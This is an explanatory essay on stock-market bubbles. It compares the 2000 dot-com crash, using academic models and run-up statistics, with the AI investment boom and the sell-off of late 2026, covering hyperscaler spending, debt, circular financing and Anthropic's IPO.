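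Neither uncertainty about growth nor a change in the discount rate can explain this price difference, because each would affect a Palm share equally whether an investor bought it directly or through 3Com. Normally, traders would remove the difference by buying 3Com shares and selling borrowed Palm shares. But few Palm shares were available to borrow, and borrowing them was expensive, so Palm's price stayed too high as long as enough optimists wanted to own the shares.

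Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, found a different kind of mispricing among companies that changed to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected. The gains were similar whether or not a company did much business online. Even if a new name signals new plans, it is hard to see why those plans should be worth as much at a company with no internet business as at one that already had customers online.

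These studies show that some prices were wrong, but they don't measure how overvalued the whole sector was. Only a small fraction of Palm's shares traded at first, and many of the companies that changed their names were tiny. Cisco and Microsoft were far larger and easier to trade, so the same errors may not have affected them as much.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different things, though real crashes can have more than one cause.

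| Observation | Obsolete incumbents | Adoption risk | Mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that fall furthest | Established companies | Companies using the technology | Whichever had become most overpriced |
| Beta of the new companies | No clear prediction | Rises sharply before adoption | No particular reason to rise |
| Boom and crash in a technology that fails | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
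| Same asset at two very different prices | No | No | Yes, if betting against it is difficult |

Pástor and Veronesi regard the rise in beta, a measure of systematic risk, as their best evidence, because theories of investor error usually don't explain it. This evidence is not decisive, since frightened investors might also sell many kinds of shares at once, and Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrationality could have played a part. Their model also doesn't explain the large overinvestment in fibre, because almost nobody in it invests in the new technology before adoption.

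Mispricing is the only one of the three explanations for the 2000 crash that accounts for Palm and the name changes. Adoption risk could have added to the later decline, when the shares of ordinary companies were falling too. Obsolescence fits the 1973–74 crash better, though probably as one cause among several. In the two rational models, the technology causes both the crash and the rise of new firms. The crash does not help those firms, which would rise even if governments or investors kept share prices from falling. A crash could still affect the outcome by cutting off venture funding, which both models leave out.

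Share sales by companies may be another clue, since managers who know that their shares are overpriced should sell more of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that when Lamont applied this test to AI, the answer in January was "not yet", but that by November the "smart money" was getting out of stocks. The clue can mislead, because companies with good uses for the money also have reason to sell shares when prices are high. Lamont's record is also a reason for caution about timing. Fortune (2026) notes that Lamont's research in 1996 argued that the market was overvalued, after which the S&P 500 doubled and the Nasdaq tripled.

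### Applying the models to AI

Fox applies Pástor and Veronesi's work to AI and concludes that the price-to-earnings ratios of AI shares will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer. Share prices could still rise if earnings grow faster than the ratios shrink. Fox adds that the models do not predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly.

FARFE, the finance foundation that gave the 2009 paper a $75,000 award, suggests in its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* that the same pattern "may be emerging again" in AI shares. This too is the foundation's view, not the economists'. Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026) argue in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds* that a wider range of possible futures can itself make AI shares more valuable, which is close to Pástor and Veronesi's earlier argument.

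Hobijn and Jovanovic's model is harder to apply to AI. They expected market value to fall relative to GDP after any major technological shift, as investors marked down the incumbents. Jovanovic guessed in 2000 that the next such technology would arrive in about 2040, but AI came sooner. Some of the largest incumbents are also building it, so investors have had less reason to expect all the gains to go to private startups.

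Pástor and Veronesi's model starts with a new economy too small to affect anyone's total wealth. Alphabet alone, by contrast, was worth nearly $5 trillion in the spring of 2026, and many people own its shares through pensions and index funds. Much of the risk in AI shares was therefore already difficult to avoid, even though businesses in the rest of the economy were still deciding how to use the technology.

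## Can the timing of a crash be predicted?

Greenspan's remark about "irrational exuberance", the best-known warning about share prices in the 1990s, came more than three years before the Nasdaq peaked. He made it on 5 December 1996, near the end of *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, a speech mostly about the history of American money and the difficulty of measuring inflation. He ​posed it as a question rather than a forecast, giving Japan's long decline as an example and naming no date or industry. He added that central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless it threatens production, jobs or stable prices.

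Even so, the remark was risky. Robert Rubin, then the Treasury secretary, had advised Greenspan not to discuss share prices in public because it would hurt his credibility, according to the R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*. The economist David Jones told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that Greenspan was thinking ahead, because if share prices rose much further, he could not raise interest rates without causing a crash.

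The Nasdaq stood at about 1,300 that day.

| | Nasdaq Composite | Value of $100 left in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1996 | About 1,300 | $100 |
| Peak, 10 March 2000 | 5,048.62 | $388 |
| Lowest close, 9 October 2002 | 1,114.11 | $86 |

An investor who sold that day missed a gain of 288% and avoided an eventual loss of 14%. Treasury bills, which paid around 5% a year for most of the period, would have turned the $100 into roughly $125 by October 2002, so the seller was ahead when the market reached its bottom. But apart from dips in the first few months, the index stayed above 1,300 until July 2002, and few professional investors could have kept their clients for that long.

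### How often a crash follows a big rise

One famous warning is weak evidence of how reliable warnings are in general. Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics, argues that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles in advance. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable strong decline, so by this definition a rise is a bubble only if the decline can be forecast.

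Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) took up this challenge in *Bubbles for Fama*. They looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, leaving out industries that were only recovering from an earlier slump. They found 40 of these "run-ups", then checked whether each was followed by a crash, again a fall of 40% or more, within the next two years.

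Crashes followed 21 of the 40 run-ups, or 53%. The chance of a crash for any industry in any two-year period was 14%. The table shows the results for rises of different sizes and for other countries from 1987 to 2012. A "further boom" is a gain over the next two years of at least 40% more than Treasury bills paid.

| Rise over two years, at least | US run-ups | Crash followed | Further boom followed | Average US return against the market, next two years | Crash followed, other countries |
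|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% | 67% |

The chance of a crash rises steeply with the size of the run-up, while the chance of a further boom does not. More volatile industries crash more often anyway, but this explains only a small part of the pattern. In other countries, the chance of a crash also rises with the run-up, though less steeply and from a higher base, since foreign industries had a 24% chance of a crash in any two-year period.

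The American percentages are based on few cases, so they are less precise than they look. The 80% in the last row, for example, is 12 cases out of 15. The 21 crashes also fall into only about eight periods, because a boom usually lifts several industries at once. Four came from the boom of 1928–29 and five from 1999–2000. Greenwood and colleagues account for this clustering in their statistics and warn that the thresholds of two years and 100% are somewhat arbitrary.

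### Why average returns look ordinary

Fama is right about average returns. Although half of these industries crash, their shares returned an average of 7% in the year after the run-up and 0% over two years, about the same as the rest of the market. Investors would therefore have gained little on average by selling them.

This is partly because the industries that did not crash did very well. In the 19 cases without a crash, shares gained an average of 46% over the two years, while in the 21 cases with one they lost an average of 42%, so the gains and losses almost exactly cancel. American software shares set off this alarm three times. They gained 128% in the two years from August 1978 and 42% in the two years from October 1992. They crashed only after the third alarm, in March 1999.

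Crashes also tend to begin months after the alarm. In the 21 industries that crashed, prices peaked about six months after it, having risen another 30% on average. Software shares rose 59% in the eleven months after March 1999, then fell so far that someone who held them for the full two years lost 36%. Shares in precious metals companies more than doubled in the nine months after December 1979, then fell 48%. That counts as a crash, but they were still up 9% two years after the alarm.

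The higher chance of a crash therefore doesn't prove that investors were making mistakes. They may have been pricing in a real chance of great success, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model, where nobody can profit by betting on the crash.

### Other warning signs

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not, using information that investors had at the time.

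| | Run-ups that crashed | Run-ups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that had issued many new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Share of the two-year rise that came in the second year | About 71% | About 64% |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year (0–100 scale) | +9 | −3 |
| Price of the whole market relative to ten years' earnings | 25 | 19 |
| Growth in sales | 29% | 23% |
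| Trading volume rank (0–100 scale) | 67 | 70 |

The first four signs helped to predict a crash, as did unusually large gains among the industry's younger companies. Sales growth did not reliably distinguish run-ups that ended in a crash from those that did not. Neither did heavy trading, although many accounts of the dot-com boom treat it as a symptom of mania. Trading was heavy in nearly all the run-ups, including those that did not end in a crash.

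When eleven signs are tested on 40 cases, one or two will probably seem to work by luck. Six signs still predict crashes in the American data after a correction that tolerates a few such errors, but only the acceleration of prices does after the strictest correction. The cases that crashed also differ only modestly from those that did not, compared with the variation within each group, so no single sign would have sorted the cases well.

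Some of the signs predicted returns as well as crashes, which is what Fama had asked for. Greenwood and colleagues found it almost impossible to beat the market over one year by selling when these signs appeared, but possible over two years or more. Moving the money into Treasury bills worked better than moving it into other shares, because the whole market tended to do badly when an industry crashed.

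### Waiting for others to sell

Prices can stay too high even when many well-funded investors know it. The usual argument is that such investors will sell, or *sell short* (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less), until the price is right again. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), a paper that shares its title with Goldfarb and Kirsch's later book, shows why they might not.

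In their model, good news first pushes prices up for sound reasons. At some unknown date prices become too high, but over-optimistic investors keep bidding them up at the same pace. Professional traders discover the overpricing one after another, and none knows whether they are among the first or the last. No trader is rich enough to bring prices down alone. The bubble bursts only when a certain fraction of them have sold, or when it reaches a maximum size.

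Suppose that traders discover a bubble at times spread evenly over twelve months, and that prices collapse once a third of them have sold. After four months, enough traders know about the bubble to end it. But if each waits eight months after finding out before selling, the first sale comes in month eight, and a third have sold only in month twelve. By then every trader knows that prices are too high, and two thirds still hold shares when the crash comes.

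Waiting to sell is rational because returns are high while the bubble lasts. If shares earn 3% a month more than a safe investment and a crash would cut their price by 30%, it makes sense to hold them as long as the chance of a crash that month is below 10%. Anyone who sells much earlier gives up most of the gains. A bubble can last longer when traders disagree more about when prices became too high.

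In the model, even news that contains little information can end a bubble if all the traders see it at once and expect one another to act on it. A fall in prices can do the same. This may be why historians have found many plausible triggers for March 2000, from interest rates to Christmas sales, and cannot agree on one. The model also implies that someone who had correctly measured how overpriced shares were would still not know when the crash would come.

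The model's weakness is that it assumes the optimistic buyers keep prices growing at a steady rate, without explaining where their money or confidence comes from.

### What hedge funds did

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, checked whether real investors behaved like this. Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions, and unlike most funds, they are free to sell short. Brunnermeier and Nagel used the quarterly reports on American shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to file from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales.

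At the end of March 2000, the managers had 31% of their share portfolios in technology, compared with 21% for the whole market. They had bought much of it in the third quarter of 1999, when the proportion rose from 16% to 29%, just before technology shares almost doubled in five months. The reports leave out short sales, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also studied the funds' returns. These rose and fell with technology shares, so most funds had not offset their technology holdings with short sales.

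As a group, the funds did not sell in time, but they timed individual shares better. One quarter before a technology share peaked, they held an average of 0.54% of the company, and by the end of the peak quarter they had cut this to 0.40%. They could sell one company's shares and buy another's because the peaks were spread out. Of about 1,000 technology shares that peaked in 1999 or 2000, only 28% did so in the first quarter of 2000. Another 20% peaked in the last quarter of 1999, and 19% in the third quarter of 2000, months after the index had started to fall.

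The two most famous managers both gave up their funds, one after avoiding technology shares and the other after buying them. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy overpriced technology shares, and in 1999 he sold nearly all that Tiger held. Clients withdrew about a quarter of one of its main funds in the last three months of that year, and in March 2000, the month of the peak, he announced that he was closing Tiger. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's largest fund, bet on a crash in early 1999, lost money and changed his mind. In the third quarter of that year, Soros's firm raised its technology holdings from under 20% of its portfolio to about 60%. Druckenmiller said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," when he resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses.

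These funds owned only about 0.3% of American shares, too little to have sustained or ended the boom. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, studied a much wider group of investors. Until March 2000, institutions of all kinds bought more of the new technology shares than individuals did. That month institutions sold heavily, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before. Griffin and colleagues take this as support for Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. The pattern fits the model, but institutions might also sell together because they read the same bad news.

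### A date that was known in advance

Part of the selling was predictable. The lock-up agreements that kept insiders from selling had published expiry dates, so in late 1999 anyone could have worked out how many internet shares insiders would soon be free to sell. By Ofek and Richardson's count, shares worth almost $300 billion had become saleable by the summer of 2000. Reported insider sales rose steeply from January 2000, and sales of new internet shares to the public, by companies and insiders together, grew fastest in March and April. Ofek and Richardson's index of internet shares fell 58% in those two months, from 1,030 to 430.

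Ofek and Richardson argue that the end of lock-ups moved prices, although in theory an event everybody can see coming should not do so on the day, because pessimists had little influence on prices until then. Internet shares were hard to borrow and so hard to sell short, and insiders who doubted the price could not sell. Once insiders were free to sell, prices began to reflect their doubts. They kept selling at about the same pace for at least six months after a typical lock-up ended, which would explain why prices drifted down instead of dropping at once.

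This is good evidence about individual companies, because their lock-ups ended on different dates and each company can be compared with the rest of the sector. It is weaker evidence about the whole crash, which happened only once. A forecaster who knew the lock-up dates could have expected pressure on prices at some point in the first half of 2000. But a great many lock-ups had also ended in late 1999, when internet shares were still rising fast.

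### Tests for explosive growth

Some economists look for bubbles in the path of prices alone. Share prices normally behave much like a *random walk*, in which each month's price is the last one plus a surprise, so past rises say almost nothing about future ones. In a bubble, rises may feed on themselves. A simple equation covers both cases:

$$p_t = \delta\, p_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $p_t$ is the logarithm of this month's price, $\varepsilon_t$ is the surprise, and $\delta$ measures how strongly the price depends on its own past. If $\delta$ is 1, the price follows a random walk. If it is greater than 1, growth is *explosive*, which means it tends to speed up.

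Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, estimated $\delta$ repeatedly, adding a month of data each time. Their test dates the start of the boom to the first month when $\delta$ is above 1 by more than chance would explain. They found explosive growth in the Nasdaq's price but not in its dividends, and dated the start to mid-1995. Phillips and colleagues' 2009 working paper gives the month as June. They argue that this supports Greenspan, because exuberance had begun well before he mentioned it.

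The test would have failed as a signal to sell. The Nasdaq did not close above 1,000 until July 1995, and its lowest close after the crash was 1,114, so someone who sold in June 1995 would never have been able to buy back at a lower price. The test may have correctly detected a change in how prices behaved, but such a change does not show that prices were too high.

Phillips, Yu and Shuping Shi later developed a version that also varies the starting date and can therefore find several booms in one long series. Applied to American share prices since the 1870s, it picks out the periods before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and the dot-com boom from late 1995. It also picks out the boom of 1955–56, although no crash followed.

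Economists usually set these tests so that a series without explosive growth has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. Checking every month raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which would reach 64% over twenty independent checks. The true figure is lower because successive months share most of their data, and newer versions of the test correct for repeated checking. A burst of volatility can also trigger an alarm. So can a run of good news about profits, which is why researchers often test prices relative to dividends or earnings instead of prices alone.

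### Using these methods on AI shares

In a 2025 paper on the AI boom, Phillips, Shi and Reshma Basele applied the newer test to the Nasdaq and seven of the largest American technology companies, using data up to January 2025, and reported speculative bubbles. The Nasdaq kept rising for most of the next two years, and it was still well above its January 2025 level after the sell-off of autumn 2026. The warning may have been wrong, and if it was right, it came early, as it did in 1995.

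Share issuance was one of the signs that helped predict crashes in Greenwood and colleagues' data. Owen Lamont also tracked it in AI shares in 2026, and his conclusion changed between January and November.

The run-up test is harder to apply to AI than to earlier booms, because it requires an industry to beat the market, and AI companies now make up much of the market. Suppose AI shares are a third of the market's value and triple in two years, while all other shares gain 20%. The market then rises by 80%, so AI shares beat it by 120 percentage points, even though they beat other shares by 180. Internet companies were only 6% of the American market in early 2000, so this problem barely affected them. A forecaster who uses the table's percentages without adjusting for AI's share of the market will probably set the chance of an AI crash too low.

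### A probability without a date

These methods can support a forecast such as "about a one in two chance of a crash within two years". Spread evenly, that is about 3% a month, roughly five times the normal rate of about 0.6%, but a crash in any particular month is still unlikely. Even after the largest run-ups, where the two-year chance is 80%, the monthly chance is below 7%.

Forecasting which companies will survive is a different problem, and industry-wide data don't help with it. The alarm of March 1999 covered 551 software companies without distinguishing between them. Hedge funds did choose among companies, and the technology shares they held beat similar shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter and 2.7% in the one after, but by the third quarter the advantage had almost disappeared. Some of the best-informed investors of the time could therefore predict which shares would do better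 perhaps six months ahead, while Amazon's shares took almost ten years to pass their old high.

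## The AI investment boom and the 2026 sell-off compared with 2000

The Nasdaq composite closed at 24,186.78 on 4 December 2026, down 2.4% on the day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was about 12% below its October record, well short of the 40% fall that defines a crash. In 2000 the index lost 34% in the five weeks after its peak. But several large companies that supply AI data centres have lost half their value or more, which is comparable with the falls of 2000.

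### From the October record to December

The first very bad day of the sell-off was 5 November, when the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026). That left the index about 12% below its record, which implies a peak near 27,600.

The worst week ended on 20 November. Croucher reports that the Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its largest weekly fall since 2020, and that its companies lost over $4 trillion in value. Those two figures are consistent if the companies had been worth about $40 trillion, which is plausible. The 10% fall is harder to reconcile with the closing levels. The index ended 4 December only 0.5% below its close of 5 November, so if it did fall 10% in between, it must have gained about 10% on the other days. Some of that gain probably came on 23 November, when the chipmaker Nvidia's board reinstated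 its chief executive and its shares rose steeply. By 3 December the index was back at 24,773, but the next day's fall wiped out Wall Street's gain for the week, as Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports.

Chip shares fell much further than the index. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). It fell another 6.4% on 4 December (the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！*, 2026). Another fall of about 15% would make this a crash in the chip sector, even if the wider market recovered.

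### What the companies spend and earn

Most of the money comes from *hyperscalers*, the few companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. In May 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend about $800 billion that year on long-lived assets such as chips, networks and buildings (*capital expenditure*), according to FXStreet's *The AI boom is starting to look like a credit bubble* (2026). The bank's estimate for 2027 was $1.1 trillion.

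By September Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast for 2027 above $1.2 trillion, but it expected the hyperscalers' businesses to bring in only about $1 trillion in cash. Dong Jing, in *AI“资本局”*, adds that the hyperscalers were spending more than 40% of their revenue on AI equipment and buildings. Together with the $800 billion, that share implies combined revenue of a little under $2 trillion a year.

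*Free cash flow*, the cash a company's business generates minus its capital expenditure, turned negative at both Amazon and Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet had been spending over $60 billion a year buying back its own shares, but it stopped and sold $50 billion of new shares instead.

The European Central Bank (ECB) examined this spending in its *Financial Stability Review* of 18 November 2026. Croucher reports that the ECB found free cash flow had turned negative that year at most American hyperscalers, and that it cited forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could invest a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

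If assets bought for $800 billion last eight years on average, they lose $100 billion in value each year. Borrowing adds $40 billion in the first year, at the after-tax rate of about 5% that hyperscalers pay according to Bank of America's figures in Xu Chao's *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”*. By this rough calculation, the 2026 spending alone has to bring in about $140 billion a year at first, in addition to covering electricity and staff. Some of that can come from better advertising or ordinary cloud services, but much of it has to come from people and businesses that pay for AI.

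OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Xinhua reports that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Media reports attributed this to a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. The shortfall comes as OpenAI prepares for a possible stock market listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

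### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in the worst week of the sell-off. It raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic's shares cost $83 in the IPO and opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

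Reports of the company's value differ. Constantin puts it at more than $2 trillion at the opening price, and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, puts it at $1.3 trillion at the close. The share price fell 13% between the two, but the closing valuation is at least 35% lower, so the two figures must use different share counts. The higher one may include shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and investors but not yet issued.

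On either count, Anthropic sold only about 5% to 7% of itself, so its price depends on trading in a small part of its shares, as Palm's did in March 2000. If insiders agreed to a typical six-month lock-up, they can sell in May 2027, and the price will then better reflect what well-informed owners think. So far the price has held up well. The shares rose more than 4% on 4 December, their seventh daily gain in a row, and reached a new high while most AI shares were falling.

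Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports an ECB warning that a wave of large IPOs could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom. IPOs, like other share sales, are an ambiguous sign, because a company may also need the money, as Anthropic does for computing.

### Borrowing on and off the balance sheet

Hyperscalers paid for data centres mostly out of their profits until late 2025, and have borrowed heavily since. By July 2026 the debt of the five largest had doubled to $350 billion (Dina, 2026, *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*). Morgan Stanley's figure, which includes leases, is $770 billion.

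In the first ten months of 2026, companies of all kinds issued more than $680 billion of debt to pay for advanced computing, according to US Federal Reserve figures reported in *美联储重磅报告* (Fan Zhijing, 2026). That was about five times as much as in the whole of 2023. The Federal Reserve says investment could soon be growing faster than it did in the telecom boom of the 1990s.

Much larger commitments do not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Typically, a hyperscaler signs a long lease on a data centre that another company will build. The builder borrows the construction money from banks, bond investors or private lenders, who accept the promised rent as security. Under American accounting rules, the lease becomes the hyperscaler's liability only when the building goes into use. For example, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the venture that built Meta's $27 billion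 Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, so the debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet.

The ECB puts such commitments at more than $4 trillion in mid-2026 for eight companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, Anthropic and the chipmaker Broadcom. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counts more than $3 trillion at seven companies. Morgan Stanley's total of $3.1 trillion includes $1.1 trillion of leases that have not begun and $1.7 trillion of agreements to buy equipment and services.

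Some of these sums are commitments to buy things rather than ordinary debt. A company that has agreed to buy $10 billion of chips will have a use for them if demand for AI is strong, but it must pay even if demand is weak, unless the seller agrees to change the contract. The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, the debt would gradually move onto the hyperscalers' own balance sheets and damage their credit ratings.

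Accounting choices can also make spending look smaller. Microsoft raised the assumed lifespan of its data centres from 15 years to 25, which moved many of its leases into a category that it excludes when calculating free cash flow. Its reported free cash flow rose, although it owed the same rent.

In a letter to members of the European Parliament, ECB president Lagarde (2026) writes that the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing has raised their borrowing costs but has had only small and temporary effects on similar companies. In July, AI companies' borrowing costs jumped, and some of them postponed bond sales. Bank of America takes this as evidence that the market can correct itself, since higher borrowing costs force companies to sell shares or spend less. The telecom companies of the 1990s had the same incentive but still took on more than $1 trillion of debt.

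### When suppliers pay their customers

In *circular finance*, a supplier provides the money its customers use to buy its products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI startup, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of new revenue, but the cash it receives is the same $10 billion it invested. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it has in effect paid $3 billion for shares it values at $10 billion. That is a bargain if the startup succeeds, but if it fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer, and some of its past revenue growth turns out to have been funded with its own money.

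Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The ECB writes that such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of both the chipmaker and the company that sells the computing power. Alphabet and Amazon also report the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic as part of their income.

Chipmakers also guarantee their customers' loans, and Xu describes two arrangements. Nvidia promises some smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue for six years so that banks will lend to them. Broadcom backs a company that borrows money, buys chips and leases them to AI developers. Broadcom guaranteed $31 billion of that company's first $35 billion of debt. The guaranteed debt had an interest rate of 5.75%, while lenders without the guarantee demanded 8.5%.

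Broadcom's guarantee covers the resale value of the chips. If a developer defaults while owing lenders $60 million and its chips sell for $35 million, Broadcom pays the missing $25 million. One such default would cost Broadcom little, but developers are most likely to default together in a slump, when used chips are also worth least. Bank of America estimates that Broadcom could have about $370 billion of these guarantees outstanding by mid-2029 if the scheme grows to its planned size.

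Telephone equipment makers similarly financed their customers around 2000. Lucent, one of the largest, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young network company, to buy and install equipment. By the autumn of 2000, Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent lost the loan and the sales.

The resemblance is close for suppliers that back young companies with weak credit. It is weaker for the industry as a whole, because hyperscalers buy many of the chips and can pay for them from their own large businesses. The guarantees also postpone the problem, because a guarantor pays nothing until a customer defaults, while a bad loan shows up in the lender's accounts fairly quickly. Croucher reports that Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. That is sensible, but it will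 probably reduce orders from customers that cannot borrow without that support.

### Facts and explanations

Commentators blame the sell-off on interest rates, debt, doubts about returns, opposition to data centres and trouble at Nvidia. All of these are real, but some may not have moved prices.

Interest rates were high and rising. The US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and investors saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate again in December. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, so they should hurt AI shares more than most. But they don't explain the fall of 4 December, because bond yields fell that day after weak employment figures.

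Voters showed their **opposition to data centres** on 3 November, siding against them in nearly all of 41 local ballots (Political Wire, November 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). *Jim Cramer Says the AI Sell-Off "Is Not Like 2000."* (Lange, 2026) reports that Cramer, a television commentator, linked the falls of the next two days to those elections. The timing fits those two days but not the start of the decline, since the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, had already fallen 10% by 3 November. Limits on construction should also help companies that already own data centres, as Cramer pointed out, while hurting those that supply new ones.

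**Nvidia**'s shares also fell for reasons specific to the company. Its co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November amid a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The shares fell 23% in the week before his return, although Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. They fell another 7.8% on 4 December. The company confirmed that its quarterly report would be late and disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial controls. These events explain much of the fall in Nvidia's shares and some of the fall in indexes in which it has a large weight, but not why Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years.

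**Doubts about returns** best fit the share price moves on 4 December. Shares in the companies that sell OpenAI chips and computing fell on the news about its revenue, while Anthropic's shares rose. Investors seem to have worried less that nobody would pay for AI than that customers would pay a rival of the company whose data centres investors had helped to fund. One day of trading is weak evidence, though, and Nvidia's late report came out at the same time and may also have affected prices.

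Debt is harder to separate from the other problems because it makes them all worse. A company that borrows to buy chips must keep paying interest while it waits for customers, whereas one that buys them out of profits can wait a few years.

### 2000 and 2026 side by side

On 22 November the Wall Street Journal compared how far the same companies' shares had fallen from their highs in 2000 and in 2026. The first four rows below give its figures, as summarised in Kommersant's *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026).

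| | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Down 60% | Down 64% |
| Oracle | Down 37% | Down 60% |
| Nvidia | Down 62% | Down 48% |
| S&P 500 | Down almost 15% | Down 12% |
| Valuation | S&P 500 at about 25 times the next year's expected earnings; many internet companies had no earnings | S&P 500 above its historical median, but lower than a year before relative to expected earnings |
| Revenue growth | US online retail sales up 70% in the last quarter of 2000, but only 11% three quarters later | Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year; OpenAI's was flat for two months |
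| Source of finance | Share sales and venture capital for dot-coms; over $1 trillion of debt for telecom companies | Profits from other businesses, with a fast-growing share of debt |
| Spare capacity | Only 2.7% of US fibre in use in 2002 | Electricity, permits and building time still limit supply, according to Bank of America |
| IPOs | 44 by internet companies in the third quarter of 1999; none in the last quarter of 2000 | The two largest in history, SpaceX and Anthropic |
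| Economy | Recession from March 2001 | Unemployment at 4%, but employers cut 6,000 jobs in November |

The comparison of share prices makes 2000 look milder than it was because it stops at the end of that year. The S&P 500 eventually fell about 49% from its peak in late March 2000. Nvidia was a small maker of graphics chips in 2000, so its share price then is a poor guide to the wider market. Cisco had the role that Nvidia has now, selling equipment to the companies building internet infrastructure.

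The 2026 sell-off has mostly hit companies that build or supply data centres, whereas in 2000 almost everything connected with the internet fell. Shares in the memory maker Micron nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value. CoreWeave's shares rose more than fourfold after it listed in 2025, then fell back to their IPO price.

The biggest difference may be in spare capacity. The fibre glut came from companies building for traffic that didn't exist, whereas AI companies are still short of electricity and finished buildings. But shortages can end quickly when so much is under construction. The price developers charge for the leading models has already more than halved between June and September 2026, as cheap *open* models, which anyone may download and run, came close to matching them. Bandwidth prices also fell fast in the telecom bust, but the fall in AI prices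 seems to come from lower costs and more competition rather than from supply outrunning demand.

### A burst bubble or a correction?

According to the Wall Street Journal, a speculative bubble is deflating in data centres and their equipment. The share prices of Micron and CoreWeave support this view, since hardly any news about profits could justify quadrupling a company's value and then halving it within months. So does the finding in *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, that share prices were far higher than lenders' pricing implied. AI also has the highest possible score on Goldfarb and Kirsch's scale of bubble risk.

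Cramer calls the same events "an orderly decline" in profitable companies whose shares had risen too high. The technology analyst Dan Ives, whom Croucher quotes, blames panic and thinks selling now is a mistake. Both comment on shares for a living and tend to be optimistic, but some good evidence supports them. Even the ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was still up 7% for the year on about 5 November.

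Current profits are weaker evidence against a crash than they appear. Cisco was profitable too, and its shares still collapsed when its customers ran out of money. Nvidia's revenue likewise comes mostly from other companies' capital spending, which is evidence that those companies expect demand for AI, not that the demand has arrived. The hyperscalers' profits are better protected because they come largely from advertising, shopping and older cloud services.

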